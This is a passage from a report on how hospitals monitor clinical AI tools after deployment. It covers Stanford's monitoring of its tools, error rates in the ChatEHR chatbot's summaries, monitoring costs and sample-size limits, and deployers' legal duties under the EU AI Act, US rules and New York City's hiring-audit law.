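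In the national survey, many hospitals named four or five parties accountable for evaluating the same models. Stanford also involves several groups, but gives each one different work. If a tool falls short on a measure, Stanford can retrain it, change its setup or retire it.

Sometimes the model works well but the workflow around it needs to change. One of Stanford's predictive models estimates a patient's risk of peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. According to OwnYourAI, a review found that measures of what happened after the model made its predictions fell short of their targets. Stanford changed the workflow, and more patients then got a diagnostic workup, though OwnYourAI's summary doesn't say how many more. A team that checked only the model's accuracy would have had no reason to change the workflow.

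Stanford uses the same three checks for generative AI. One tool has a language model read the records of hospital patients and flag those who might be suitable for hospice care. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, describe how the hospital monitors this and six similar tools:

- For system integrity, software logs every error and delay. Staff also extract some old test patients' records again from time to time and compare them with the originals, which can reveal that a data feed has broken or that doctors now document something differently.
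- For performance, clinicians record whether they agree with the tool. They agreed with 81% of the hospice tool's suggestions. The team also keeps a set of past cases that clinicians have labelled, and reruns it whenever a supplier updates or withdraws the underlying language model.
- For impact, the team counts what happens next. Only 20% of the patients whom clinicians confirmed as suitable got a referral to inpatient hospice care.

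The gap between 81% and 20% is a good reason to measure impact separately and gives the hospital something to investigate, but it does not prove that the tool is failing. "Suitable" included patients who might become suitable later, and some patients may not have wanted hospice care. *How to Monitor AI Model Performance in Healthcare*, a guide from the software company Censinet, reports that Stanford will adjust or retire the tool if too many clinicians answer "Not relevant".

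The 81% works like a positive predictive value, so it does not cover patients the tool failed to flag. The team adds clinicians' answers to its labelled cases, but if clinicians review only flagged patients, those additions won't include missed patients either. What counts as a good percentage also depends on the tool's purpose. Stanford's screen for infections after surgery has a target of only 10%, because it is meant to miss as few infections as possible and let a trained reviewer discard the false alarms.

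Even Stanford has no performance figure for some of the seven tools, including one that selects patients to move to a less intensive site, because it launched them before it began collecting feedback consistently.

### Monitoring a chatbot

Stanford's hardest case is ChatEHR, a chatbot that answers questions about a patient's record. The hospital can't write a test for every possible question, so Shah and colleagues sort the logs to find out what people ask for and then test the most common tasks. They started with the 719 summaries in a tenth of the conversations from September to December 2025, splitting each summary into separate claims and comparing the claims with the patient's record.

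The average summary contained 2.33 claims that the record did not support. Of these, about 0.73 had no basis in the record and 1.60 contradicted it, for example by giving the wrong laboratory value. If the sample was typical, the chatbot produced about 16,000 unsupported claims in twelve weeks.

Users' ratings would have been much more favourable, and a hospital that relied on them would not have known the error rate. Only about 5% of users gave feedback, and 73% of the ratings for summaries of a patient's history were positive, although half of all the summaries in the sample had at least two unsupported claims. Some of the errors may have been trivial, and users may have corrected others without reporting them.

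Stanford knew about the errors before it offered the chatbot to all its doctors. In the July 2025 pilot, the chatbot's summaries averaged 2.49 unsupported claims each. Executives reviewed the results in August and approved the rollout, which included a training video on the need to verify answers before relying on them. This may have been a sensible decision, since a doctor without the chatbot can also misread a long record. But one of the best-equipped hospitals in the country had measured a fault at system level and then left individual users to deal with it.

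### How much evidence there is

Few hospitals have published anything comparable. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases for studies of clinical AI after its development. They screened 628 records and found 18 that qualified, but only a few of those dealt with monitoring in live use. Most of the 18 came from rich countries, and radiology was heavily represented.

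Some studies describe monitoring that led to a correction. One team tracked failures in sending cases to its algorithm, then changed the routing rules and replaced a model. Another had consultants give a second reading and tracked patients who came back, which can reveal cases that the AI missed. However, El Arab and colleagues found hardly any experiments that tested monitoring. Nobody has shown in a trial that patients do better in hospitals with a monitoring programme, or how much monitoring is enough.

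The review left out preprints and hospitals' internal reports, so it would have missed the Stanford framework. More monitoring probably happens than appears in journals, but interviews suggest that much of it is basic, even at large academic centres. In *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, a chief medical informatics officer recalled that about five years earlier their centre had monitored nothing, and had then decided to check its models at least once a year. A doctor at another centre said that staff compared a tool's performance with its published results "at some time point down the road".

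Useful monitoring can be simple. IHI's *AI Monitoring* describes a model that predicted which heart failure patients would return to hospital. Its AUROC was above the usual standard, so the data scientists were satisfied. The oversight committee then asked how many of the model's flags were correct, and learned that most were wrong. Anyone on the committee could have asked that question, but answering it took someone who could link the flags to later admissions.

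### What it costs

The best published figure for how much work an evaluation takes also comes from Stanford. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit of two models for advance care planning, which means talking to patients about the care they would want if they became seriously ill. The audit took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months, according to KFF Health News.

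The hours are fairly modest. At $120 an hour, the doctor's wage Shah and colleagues use in their estimates, 115 hours would cost about $14,000, or $7,000 per model. A hospital that audited ten models a year, with the same hours per model, would need about a third of one full-time employee. Auditing all ten every quarter would take more than one full-time employee, though repeat audits should be quicker because the team can reuse its code.

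The delay is a bigger problem. The audit took most of a year, although it was only three weeks' work for one person, probably because it depended on so many people. The paper has 27 authors, from departments that include oncology, primary care and palliative care. An alert that began to fail when such an audit started could fail for months before anyone saw the results. A less experienced hospital might also need far more than 115 hours, since it would have to learn the methods first.

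Running the AI is cheap by comparison. ChatEHR's language models cost Stanford about $1,500 a month, or 16 cents a query. That excludes the engineers, data scientists and clinicians who built the system and check it. Shah and colleagues give no separate figure for the staff's time.

Stanford can set these costs against large expected benefits. It estimates that ChatEHR and the related tools will save $6 million in their first year, though part of that estimate is uncertain because it assumes that each chatbot query saves ten minutes. Other benefits depend on Stanford being busy. One tool identifies patients who can move to a less intensive site, and Stanford expects at least $2.4 million a year in extra revenue from filling the beds they leave. A rural hospital with empty beds would gain almost nothing from the same tool, so it would find it harder to justify paying someone to monitor it.

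Robert Califf, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), doubted that a single American health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical care, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Experts* (2025). That seems too strong given Stanford's work and Mass General Brigham's test of Epic's new sepsis model, but it is closer to the truth for ordinary hospitals. IHI reports that most health systems lack the staff or funding for comprehensive monitoring and can't yet buy a ready-made product that does all of it.

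### The problem of small numbers

Some hospitals could not measure their tools properly even with Stanford's budget, as the earlier comparison of a rural hospital and a teaching hospital suggested. If a sepsis score really catches 60% of cases, the 95% margin of error on a year's measurement is about

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / n),

where *n* is the number of sepsis cases. This comes to 15 percentage points at the small rural hospital, with 40 cases a year, and 2 at the teaching hospital, with 2,000.

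The earlier estimate of 190 cases to detect a fall from 60% to 50% was for a test that can also detect improvements. A hospital that tests only for a decline, with the same 80% chance of detecting it and a 5% risk of a false alarm, needs about 150. That assumes the hospital already knows the old figure was 60%. If it has to estimate that figure from its own patients, it needs about 305 cases from before the fall and 305 from after it.

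| | 40 cases a year | 2,000 cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| Likely range of results after one year, if true sensitivity is 60% | 45% to 75% | 58% to 62% |
| Time to detect a fall to 50%, if the old figure is known | Nearly 4 years | About a month |
| Time needed if the hospital must also measure the old figure | About 15 years | Under 4 months |
| Time to detect a fall to 30%, if the old figure is known | About 6 months | About 4 days |

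Few hospitals will keep the same version of a model for 15 years. Measurement is still worthwhile because the small hospital could notice a collapse in the model's performance within months, but it would probably miss a decline that affected one sepsis patient in ten. Checking for bias would be even harder. If ten of its 40 patients belonged to an ethnic minority, the likely range for that group would be 30% to 90%.

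*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends formal tests of this kind in place of subjective judgement, but lists a shortage of cases with known outcomes as an unsolved problem. A hospital can pay doctors to review records and establish who really had sepsis, which would ease part of the shortage, but it can't increase the number of sepsis patients it sees. A small hospital should pay first for checks that don't need such cases, such as watching for a sudden drop in alerts or running made-up patients through the software.

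### Pooling cases

Four small hospitals with 40 cases a year each could detect the fall to 50% in about a year if they pooled their cases, and 15 such hospitals could detect it in three months.

Pooling helps detect faults that affect every hospital, such as a bad update, but can hide local ones. If sensitivity fell from 60% to 50% at one of the 15 hospitals, perhaps because its laboratory had changed a code, the pooled figure would drop by less than one percentage point. Each hospital would still have to check its own data feeds.

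Two NHS trusts have tried out a shared monitoring platform. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, ran old chest X-rays through two commercial AI tools as though they were new. The X-rays stayed at each trust, and only summary results went to a central dashboard. The platform did not need to know the correct diagnoses, because it tracked three indirect signs of trouble:

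- unusual images, such as poor-quality scans
- changes in how often the AI reported each finding, after allowing for patients' age and sex
- changes in how often human readers accepted the AI's findings

For the second of these, the platform added up the evidence scan by scan and raised an alarm if the odds of a finding seemed to have doubled or halved. The researchers set the limits so that each test had about a 5% chance of a false alarm. Hospitals would still have to investigate some false alarms. A tool that reports 20 findings, each tested for both a doubling and a halving, would produce about two on average over a period as long as the study.

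The AI's output was mostly stable. Readers' agreement with it stayed steady at one trust but rose over ten sessions at the other. The researchers interpret this rise as possible automation bias, but the readers may instead have learned when to rely on the tool. Someone would have to establish the correct diagnoses to find out, and the platform is meant to avoid that work.

The study is better evidence that trusts can install such a system than that the system catches faults. It was a simulation, and neither supplier updated its model during the study, so the platform was not tested on one of the most common causes of trouble. One trust's raw data expired after 30 days, before the researchers extracted them, so they could report on images and AI output only at the other trust. The authors also include people from Newton's Tree, which makes the platform and has an obvious interest in a good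 result.

Pooling may be easier for language models, because hospitals use the same few models for many tasks. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes monitoring them by capability, such as summarising, across all the tools that rely on it. Hospitals could compare results without sharing patients' data, but they would have to log their use of the models in a standard way. The paper acknowledges that this would miss staff who write their own prompts without telling anyone. The approach is still a proposal, with no results from hospitals.

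### Leaving it to the supplier

The supplier of a widely used tool is well placed to pool results. If 100 small hospitals each sent it 40 sepsis cases a year, it could detect the fall to 50% in about two weeks. It could then repair the model, which most of its customers cannot do. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, suggests requiring suppliers to monitor their products.

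A supplier that monitors its own system has a conflict of interest, since finding a fault may lose it sales or expose it to claims. Suppliers also tend to choose the definition of success. Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, and the developer of the care-management algorithm chose to predict costs. Supplier monitoring would be more credible if hospitals or an outside body chose the definitions and could see the results for each site.

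Suppliers also need hospitals' help to calculate sensitivity. They may see every score their software produces, but hospitals have to tell them which patients fell ill. The hospitals with the fewest staff would have the most trouble sending that information, so their patients could be missing from suppliers' figures.

A cheaper alternative is to retest a tool from time to time on a fixed set of labelled cases. The think tank Paragon Health Institute recommends this in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, and its version would not require companies to share code or hospitals to share patient data. Retesting would be good at catching faulty updates, and a tiny hospital would benefit as much as a large one. But because the test cases never change, a tool could keep passing after hospitals' real patients had changed.

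### Contracts and outside help

A hospital can write monitoring into the contract when it buys a tool. IHI advises hospitals to require, at a minimum, monitoring at set intervals, to name the measures and reporting format, and to agree what result would trigger a formal review of whether to keep the tool. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends that contracts also divide the monitoring duties between supplier and hospital. It lists technical matters, such as software updates and error rates, clinical ones, such as missed cases, and organisational ones, such as staff training. The supplier is the natural choice for most of the technical work and the hospital for the training. They are more likely to disagree about missed cases, because the diagnoses are held by the hospital and the model by the supplier.

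Those who propose how to divide responsibility for AI often have a stake in the outcome. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports on a brief from the American Medical Association that gives doctors, developers and health organisations distinct responsibilities. The association represents doctors, who stand to benefit if others share the blame when AI causes harm. The brief may still be right, because doctors are badly placed to detect a decline in a model's performance.

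I have found no study that compares hospitals with and without such contract terms.

The National Programme for IT is a discouraging precedent, because the Department of Health carried on with Lorenzo after finding far more defects than the contract allowed. A small hospital has much less bargaining power than the Department and may have to accept the supplier's standard contract. Someone at the hospital also has to read the reports the contract requires.

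For hospitals without analysts, IHI suggests academic partners or outside consultants. Hospitals in a larger system, like Mass General Brigham's two critical access hospitals, can rely on their parent organisation. In DiMe's *Beyond Deployment*, Susannah Rose, who works on AI governance at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, calls for health systems to share what they learn. The evidence is better for belonging to a hospital system than for joining a looser network, as there are hardly any published results on looser networks.

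Outside helpers have interests too. Consultants earn more if the work continues, and a teaching hospital may be evaluating a tool that its own researchers helped develop. Outside helpers also usually lack the authority to change anything. Rose warns that a dashboard can work perfectly while nobody acts on it, and adds that often nobody in an organisation is responsible for its AI. A borrowed analyst could produce an excellent report for a hospital where nobody is responsible for the AI and see no result.

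### Using AI to check AI

Hospitals short of staff might hope to automate the checking. Stanford HAI's brief describes a system that automatically checks software used to detect bleeding in the brain. Several other models analyse the same scan, and the system uses their results to estimate how reliable the main tool's answer is. Doctors can then examine the doubtful scans more closely, and the hospital can track whether doubtful results are becoming more common. However, models with similar training may make the same mistakes, so the system could report high confidence in a wrong answer.

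For generative AI, a second language model can judge the first one's output. But the judge may also change when its developer updates it or the hospital revises its instructions. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends having the judge periodically rescore a fixed set of clinician-labelled cases to check whether its standards have shifted. Clinicians should also review new cases, since the fixed set may no longer resemble current patients. If the judge controls which outputs reach users, clinicians need to sample both the outputs it accepts and those it rejects.

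Stanford's experience suggests that such review is necessary. Its software sorts ChatEHR queries by medical task, but two clinicians who checked 100 queries agreed with the software only 73.5% of the time on average. Sorting a query incorrectly doesn't directly harm patients, but it could mislead the hospital about what staff use the chatbot for, and so about what to test.

Experts told KFF Health News that using AI to check other AI would require organisations to spend even more, because a person would have to monitor both. Companies that sell AI may also sell the tools for checking it, and a hospital that buys both from the same company does not get an independent check.

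Small hospitals can measure errors more easily in generative tools than in sepsis scores, because even a small hospital produces thousands of notes and summaries a year. If clinicians checked a random 300 and found errors in 10%, the hospital would know the true rate to within about 3 percentage points. At ten minutes each, the checks would take 50 hours and cost about $6,000 at the doctor's wage Stanford uses, so a modest grant could fund a useful measurement.

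## What does the law now require of deployers?

Hospitals that can't afford much oversight may still have a legal duty to provide some. The EU's AI Act sets the most detailed duties for organisations that use AI, but the main ones will not apply before December 2027. American hospitals already have to look for discrimination in the tools that guide patient care. But from 28 December 2026, federal rules will no longer require software companies to tell them how predictive tools were built and tested.

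### Which hospital tools the AI Act covers

Most of the Act's duties concern *high-risk* systems. A system is high-risk if its purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III. It is also high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess that product before it goes on sale. The EU's medical device rules generally require such an assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so most clinical AI is high-risk under the second test.

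| Hospital tool | Why it is high-risk | Deployer duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis score or X-ray reader sold as a medical device | Regulated product | 2 August 2028 |
| Software that triages emergency patients or ranks emergency calls | Listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| Software a public authority uses to decide who is eligible for health services | Listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| Software that screens job applicants or monitors staff | Listed use | 2 December 2027 |
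| Appointment booking, billing, drafting of notes | Usually not high-risk | No duties under Article 26 |

A triage tool may also be a medical device, in which case a hospital would be wise to plan for the earlier date. The last row leaves out some tools that need checking. The VA rated its note-drafting product high-impact, but a European hospital using a similar one would usually have no duty under the Act to monitor it, unless the product also suggested diagnoses.

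The duties for listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The *Article 26* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives both new dates. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that a listed system on the market before 2 December 2027 will have to meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not anyone modifies them. A private hospital that bought a triage tool in 2026 could therefore use it for many years without having any of these duties. It would also have a reason to avoid a major update, even one that made the tool more accurate.

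The rules for medical devices could still change. Orrick notes that the European Commission can now limit the Act's requirements where a product's own rules already contain equivalent ones, and has until 2 August 2028 to clarify how this will work. The duties for AI in regulated products start on the same day, so hospitals may have little notice of what they must do.

### What Article 26 requires

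Article 26 of the Act lists the deployer's duties. The amendment changed when these duties start but not what they are, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

A deployer must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the system according to the provider's instructions. Several of the deployer's other duties refer back to those instructions. Article 13 requires them to state the system's intended purpose, its level of accuracy, its known risks and the maintenance it needs. A hospital that set a sepsis alert at the recommended threshold and trained its nurses as directed would have followed the instructions, even if the alert missed many cases.

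Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that these people can understand its limits, notice anomalies, disregard its output and stop it. Clinicians who review one output at a time are badly placed to notice a decline in the system's performance, but Article 26 does not restrict the job to them. A hospital could give it to an analyst who sees the results for all patients. It could also give it to the doctors who receive the alerts, and many hospitals probably will, because they already employ those doctors.

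Where a deployer controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A hospital at least partly controls its laboratory codes, its drug codes and how quickly it tests blood. When the Brigham's code for amiodarone changed, nobody connected the change with the thyroid alert. To meet this duty, a hospital would need someone who knows which tools depend on which codes and hears about changes before they happen.

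The monitoring duty is the nearest the Act comes to requiring system-level oversight, but its wording is loose. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor the system's operation "on the basis of the instructions for use" and, where relevant, inform the provider. It doesn't specify measures, a schedule or how much decline is too much. If the instructions tell the hospital to compare a sample of scores with diagnoses every quarter, it has to do so. If they tell it only to watch for error messages, it could argue that doing so is enough. The strength of the duty therefore depends largely on instructions written by the provider, which might not want its customers to monitor the system closely.

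Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system throughout its life, using data that deployers may supply. Pooling this data could solve the problem of small numbers, but the article does not clearly give a hospital the right to see the pooled results. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's requirements must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, and tell deployers. A modest decline at one hospital may not break any requirement, so the hospital could still have to wait for a repair.

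A deployer must suspend a system if it has reason to consider that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. After a serious incident, such as a death to which the system contributed, it must immediately inform first the provider and then the authorities. Both duties depend on the deployer knowing that something is wrong. When a hospital patient dies after a sepsis alert fails to fire, the record shows a death from sepsis, and staff may never connect it with the software.

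Duties that apply only once a deployer knows of a problem can also discourage it from looking for one. A hospital that tests how well its sepsis score works and gets a bad result may have to stop using the score and report the result, while one that has tested nothing has no result to act on. The monitoring duty is meant to prevent this, but it may require very little, for the reasons above.

A hospital that had let its staff's skills lapse, or had cut posts when it bought an AI tool, could find suspending the tool as hard as England's Department of Health found leaving Fujitsu. Article 26 doesn't require a deployer to have a fallback.

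Deployers must keep any automatic system logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Six months is too short to reveal a slow fault like the one in the Brigham's thyroid alert. The logs also record what the system did but not what happened to the patient, so a hospital has to join them to its clinical records to work out how often the system was right.

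An employer must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers must tell people when a listed system makes or helps to make decisions about them, so an emergency patient should learn that software helped to set their place in the queue. This duty doesn't cover a patient whose sepsis score comes from a medical device. Public authorities may use a listed system only if the provider has registered it, and all deployers must cooperate with regulators.

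The Act treats a bank as having met the monitoring duty if it complies with the governance rules in EU financial services law. There is no such provision for hospitals, perhaps because few health systems have governance rules as developed as those for banks. National authorities can fine a deployer that breaches Article 26 up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, but each member state decides whether and how much its public bodies can be fined, so a public hospital may face no fine.

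### When a deployer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's much heavier duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider is then no longer the system's legal provider, but it must normally supply documents, describe known faults and give technical access.

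This rule makes it riskier for a hospital to correct a tool itself. Local tuning is unlikely to count as a substantial modification if the provider planned for it when the system was assessed, as a European supplier of something like Epic's second sepsis model presumably would. But rebuilding the model to fix a fault might well count as one. The rule's purpose is sensible, since someone has to be responsible for a changed model, but a hospital's lawyers may advise leaving a mediocre model alone.

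Chatbots pose a bigger risk. A hospital that set up a general-purpose chatbot to triage emergency patients would change its purpose to one listed as high-risk, and so become its provider. Eduverse includes the exception to the duty to cooperate. If the original company has clearly specified that its product is not to be turned into a high-risk system, it doesn't have to hand over the documentation. The hospital could then have all the duties of a provider without any of the information it needs to meet them. Some hospitals might become providers without a decision by managers, if staff started using the chatbot for triage, although it isn't obvious that a few employees' habits would count as the hospital changing the product's purpose.

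### Impact assessments

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how a system will affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The duty covers only listed uses, so a public hospital has to assess its triage software, but not a sepsis score that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

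The assessment must describe how and how often the hospital will use the system, which groups of people it may affect, what could harm them and how human oversight will work. It must also set out what the hospital will do if harm occurs, including its arrangements for governance and complaints. This requirement is the closest the Act comes to Stanford's practice of deciding in advance who must respond to a bad result. The hospital must send the results to the authorities and update the assessment if it goes out of date.

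A hospital can write all this without measuring anything. In similar cases, it can rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. Since the 2026 amendment, it can also refer to its data protection assessment instead of repeating it. The AI Office, the Commission's body for enforcing parts of the Act, will also supply a questionnaire. These provisions save small hospitals a lot of paperwork, but they also make it easier to produce an assessment that has little to do with how the hospital uses the tool.

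### The American nondiscrimination rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which include nearly all hospitals. The Department of Health and Human Services applied this ban to *patient care decision support tools* in a 2024 rule. The term covers anything used to support clinical decisions, from a neural network to a paper flowchart.

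Since May 2025, the rule has required hospitals to make ongoing reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate. Nearly every clinical model uses age, so a hospital that read the rule literally would have to examine almost everything it runs. A hospital that looked only for race would miss a lot, including tools like the care-management algorithm that passed over sick Black patients, which did not use race as an input.

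When HHS issued the rule, it said that what counts as reasonable depends partly on the hospital's size and resources, and that it would expect more of a large hospital with an IT department than of a small practice. That seems fair, and it avoids demanding the impossible from a hospital with ten minority sepsis patients a year. But it also gives patients of small hospitals less protection, and the rule doesn't provide anyone else to do the checking.

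The rule concerns discrimination, not oversight in general, so a sepsis alert that missed 85% of cases in every group of patients would not breach it. HHS also said that these duties do not extend to scheduling or billing tools, although the general ban on discrimination still applies. The duties would probably not cover the double-booking tool that clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco examined.

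### The end of the federal model card

The federal office for health IT, ONC, certifies electronic record software. Hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, so ONC can influence what hospitals receive by setting requirements for the companies that sell it. From January 2025 it required these companies to provide 31 *source attributes* for each predictive tool they supplied with their certified software. People often call such a list a model card or compare it to a food label. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of the attributes, including who developed and funded the tool, its intended use, uses it is unsuitable for, the data behind it and whether it uses demographic information. Companies also had to make the attributes available to users in plain language and manage the tools' risks.

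ONC's HTI-5 rule, released on 26 October 2026, ends both requirements. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* confirms that the rule appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October and takes effect on 28 December, except for a few provisions that start on 1 January 2027. Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) reports that the rule also ends federal audits of how companies monitor their models for drift.

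ONC gave several reasons. Clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. HHS expects HTI-5, which removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria and revises seven, to save $1.55 billion in total, only part of it from the model cards. In the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), HHS also argues that companies will have more time for what their customers need and that more companies will enter the market. More entrants would help hospitals that feel trapped by their current supplier.

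Most commenters on this part of the proposal wanted to keep the model cards. Nonalgorithmic reports that some of them said the information was needed by the hospital staff who buy AI tools, govern them and check their safety, and that clinicians were never the main readers. An AI committee could read the card before a tool went live and later compare the supplier's figures with its own. According to TechTarget, the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision support requirements as they were. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) defended the cards as a help to regulators, calling transparency "the building block for accountability".

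I think the commenters have the stronger argument. A doctor on a night shift doesn't read the procurement file for a CT scanner either, but nobody concludes that the hospital shouldn't keep that file. To show that the cards were useless, ONC would need evidence about whether hospital committees used them, and its point about clinicians doesn't address that. There was also little time to find out whether the cards were useful, because HHS published its proposal to remove them on 29 December 2025, less than a year after they became compulsory. Reed Smith notes that the proposal cited both a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, so evidence of use might not have changed the outcome.

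Still, hospitals could overrate the model cards they are losing, which contain the supplier's own account of its product. Epic's first sepsis model looked good when measured against Epic's definition of sepsis, and a card reporting that result would have been accurate but rather misleading. Hospitals could use the cards to decide what to test, but they still needed to test the models on their own patients.

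ONC treated privacy and security differently. It proposed dropping all 13 criteria in that area but kept them after objections. Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, reports that small and rural providers were the most worried, because they have the least power to get such features written into a contract. Gayed, an investment writer who approves of HTI-5, defends the distinction by arguing that buyers cannot easily verify security for themselves. But most buyers can't easily verify a predictive model either. A small hospital that wants the 31 attributes will now have to ask for them in its contract, with no more bargaining power than it has over security.

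HTI-5 also weakens the nondiscrimination rule that ONC pointed to as a remaining safeguard. When HHS judges whether a hospital made reasonable efforts, it can consider whether the developer had told the hospital about a risk of discrimination. Developers of predictive tools no longer have to provide the information that would have warned many hospitals. A hospital that hears nothing from the developer may therefore meet its legal duty without its patients being any safer. FDA review will not fill this gap for every tool, because many of the predictive tools inside record systems fall outside it.

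The American College of Physicians (2026) worried that HTI-5 as proposed would shift liability to doctors and add to the burdens on small, independent and rural practices. It was commenting on the whole proposal, which went much further than the final rule.

### The Joint Commission's guidance

American hospitals pay close attention to the Joint Commission, the private body that accredits most of them. In September 2025 it published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. The guidance recommends seven things:

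- a governance structure and policies for AI
- privacy for patients, and openness with them about AI
- data security
- continuing checks on quality
- confidential reporting of AI safety incidents
- assessment of risk and bias
- training for staff

The advice on quality is closer to system-level oversight than anything in American law. Hospitals should ask suppliers how they tested a tool, specify in the contract who will monitor it, and watch most closely the tools closest to decisions about patients. The advice on incidents would help fill the gap in the VA's reporting form.

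All this is voluntary, and the guidance leaves each hospital to decide how often to test a tool and what result would be bad enough to stop using it. A hospital with analysts could turn the guidance into a working programme, while one without them could adopt the policies, set up the committee and get no further. The coalition includes companies that sell AI, which may prefer guidance that leaves the details open. But it would also have been hard to write a detailed standard that suited both a 25-bed hospital and Stanford.

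### Colorado

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American state law on high-risk AI, then repealed it before it took effect. The governor signed its replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It applies from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The law covers automated tools that materially influence "consequential decisions" about consumers.

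Colorado's replacement law drops most of the provisions that would have required oversight of a whole system. The 2024 law would have made deployers run a risk management programme. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that the new law removes the requirement for impact assessments, and DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that it also removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. According to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, the remaining requirements mostly concern transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review.

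Human review can help someone whom a tool has treated unfairly if they find out and complain. A deployer could also detect a wider decline by analysing the records, which is a separate task from keeping them.

### Matching the duties to the work

Each of these duties depends on some part of oversight, and a deployer that can't do that part will struggle to do more than comply on paper.

| Duty | Oversight step it depends on | What the deployer needs |
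|---|---|---|
| Follow the provider's instructions (AI Act) | Knowing which tools are running, and for what | An up-to-date list, including tools inside larger packages |
| Assign competent people (AI Act) | Naming an owner | Staff time, training and power to stop the tool |
| Control input data (AI Act) | Noticing changes | Someone who tracks codes, tests and data feeds |
| Monitor operation (AI Act) | Measuring performance repeatedly | Outcomes linked to outputs, and enough cases |
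| Report risks and serious incidents (AI Act) | Deciding how to respond | A way to connect harm to a patient with the tool |
| Suspend use (AI Act) | Withdrawing the tool | A fallback, and staff who can work without the tool |
| Keep logs for at least six months (AI Act) | Measuring performance | Storage, and an analyst to join logs to patient records |
| Assess impact on rights (AI Act, listed uses) | Deciding in advance how to respond | Knowledge of the people affected, and facts from the provider |
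| Find and reduce discrimination (Section 1557) | Measuring performance for each group | A list of each tool's inputs, and enough patients in each group |
| Check quality after go-live (Joint Commission, voluntary) | Measuring performance and deciding how to respond | Analysts, or a supplier that agrees to monitor |
| Provide human review and keep records (Colorado) | Case-level review | Reviewers with time and authority to change a decision |

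## Do legal duties produce oversight where capacity is lacking?

The EU's main duties for deployers do not apply yet, so nobody knows whether they will lead hospitals to monitor their AI. Three older American duties give some idea. New York City requires employers to audit hiring software for bias, Medicare requires hospitals to review the safety of their electronic records, and bank supervisors have expected banks to check their models since 2011.

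### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers in New York City to have an independent auditor test certain hiring and promotion software for bias every year. They must post a summary of the results on their website and tell applicants that they use the software.

The audit compares how often the software favours people of different sexes and ethnic groups. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply, and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The women's *impact ratio* is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so it does not stop an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 from continuing to use the software.

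In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants.

The study does not conclude that the other 95% were breaking the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other evidence, so two employers could use the same program and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and 23 of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails said that it did not apply to them. An employer that posts nothing may have no such software, may never have heard of the law, or may have an audit it does not want to publish. Outsiders can therefore count only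 the employers that comply.

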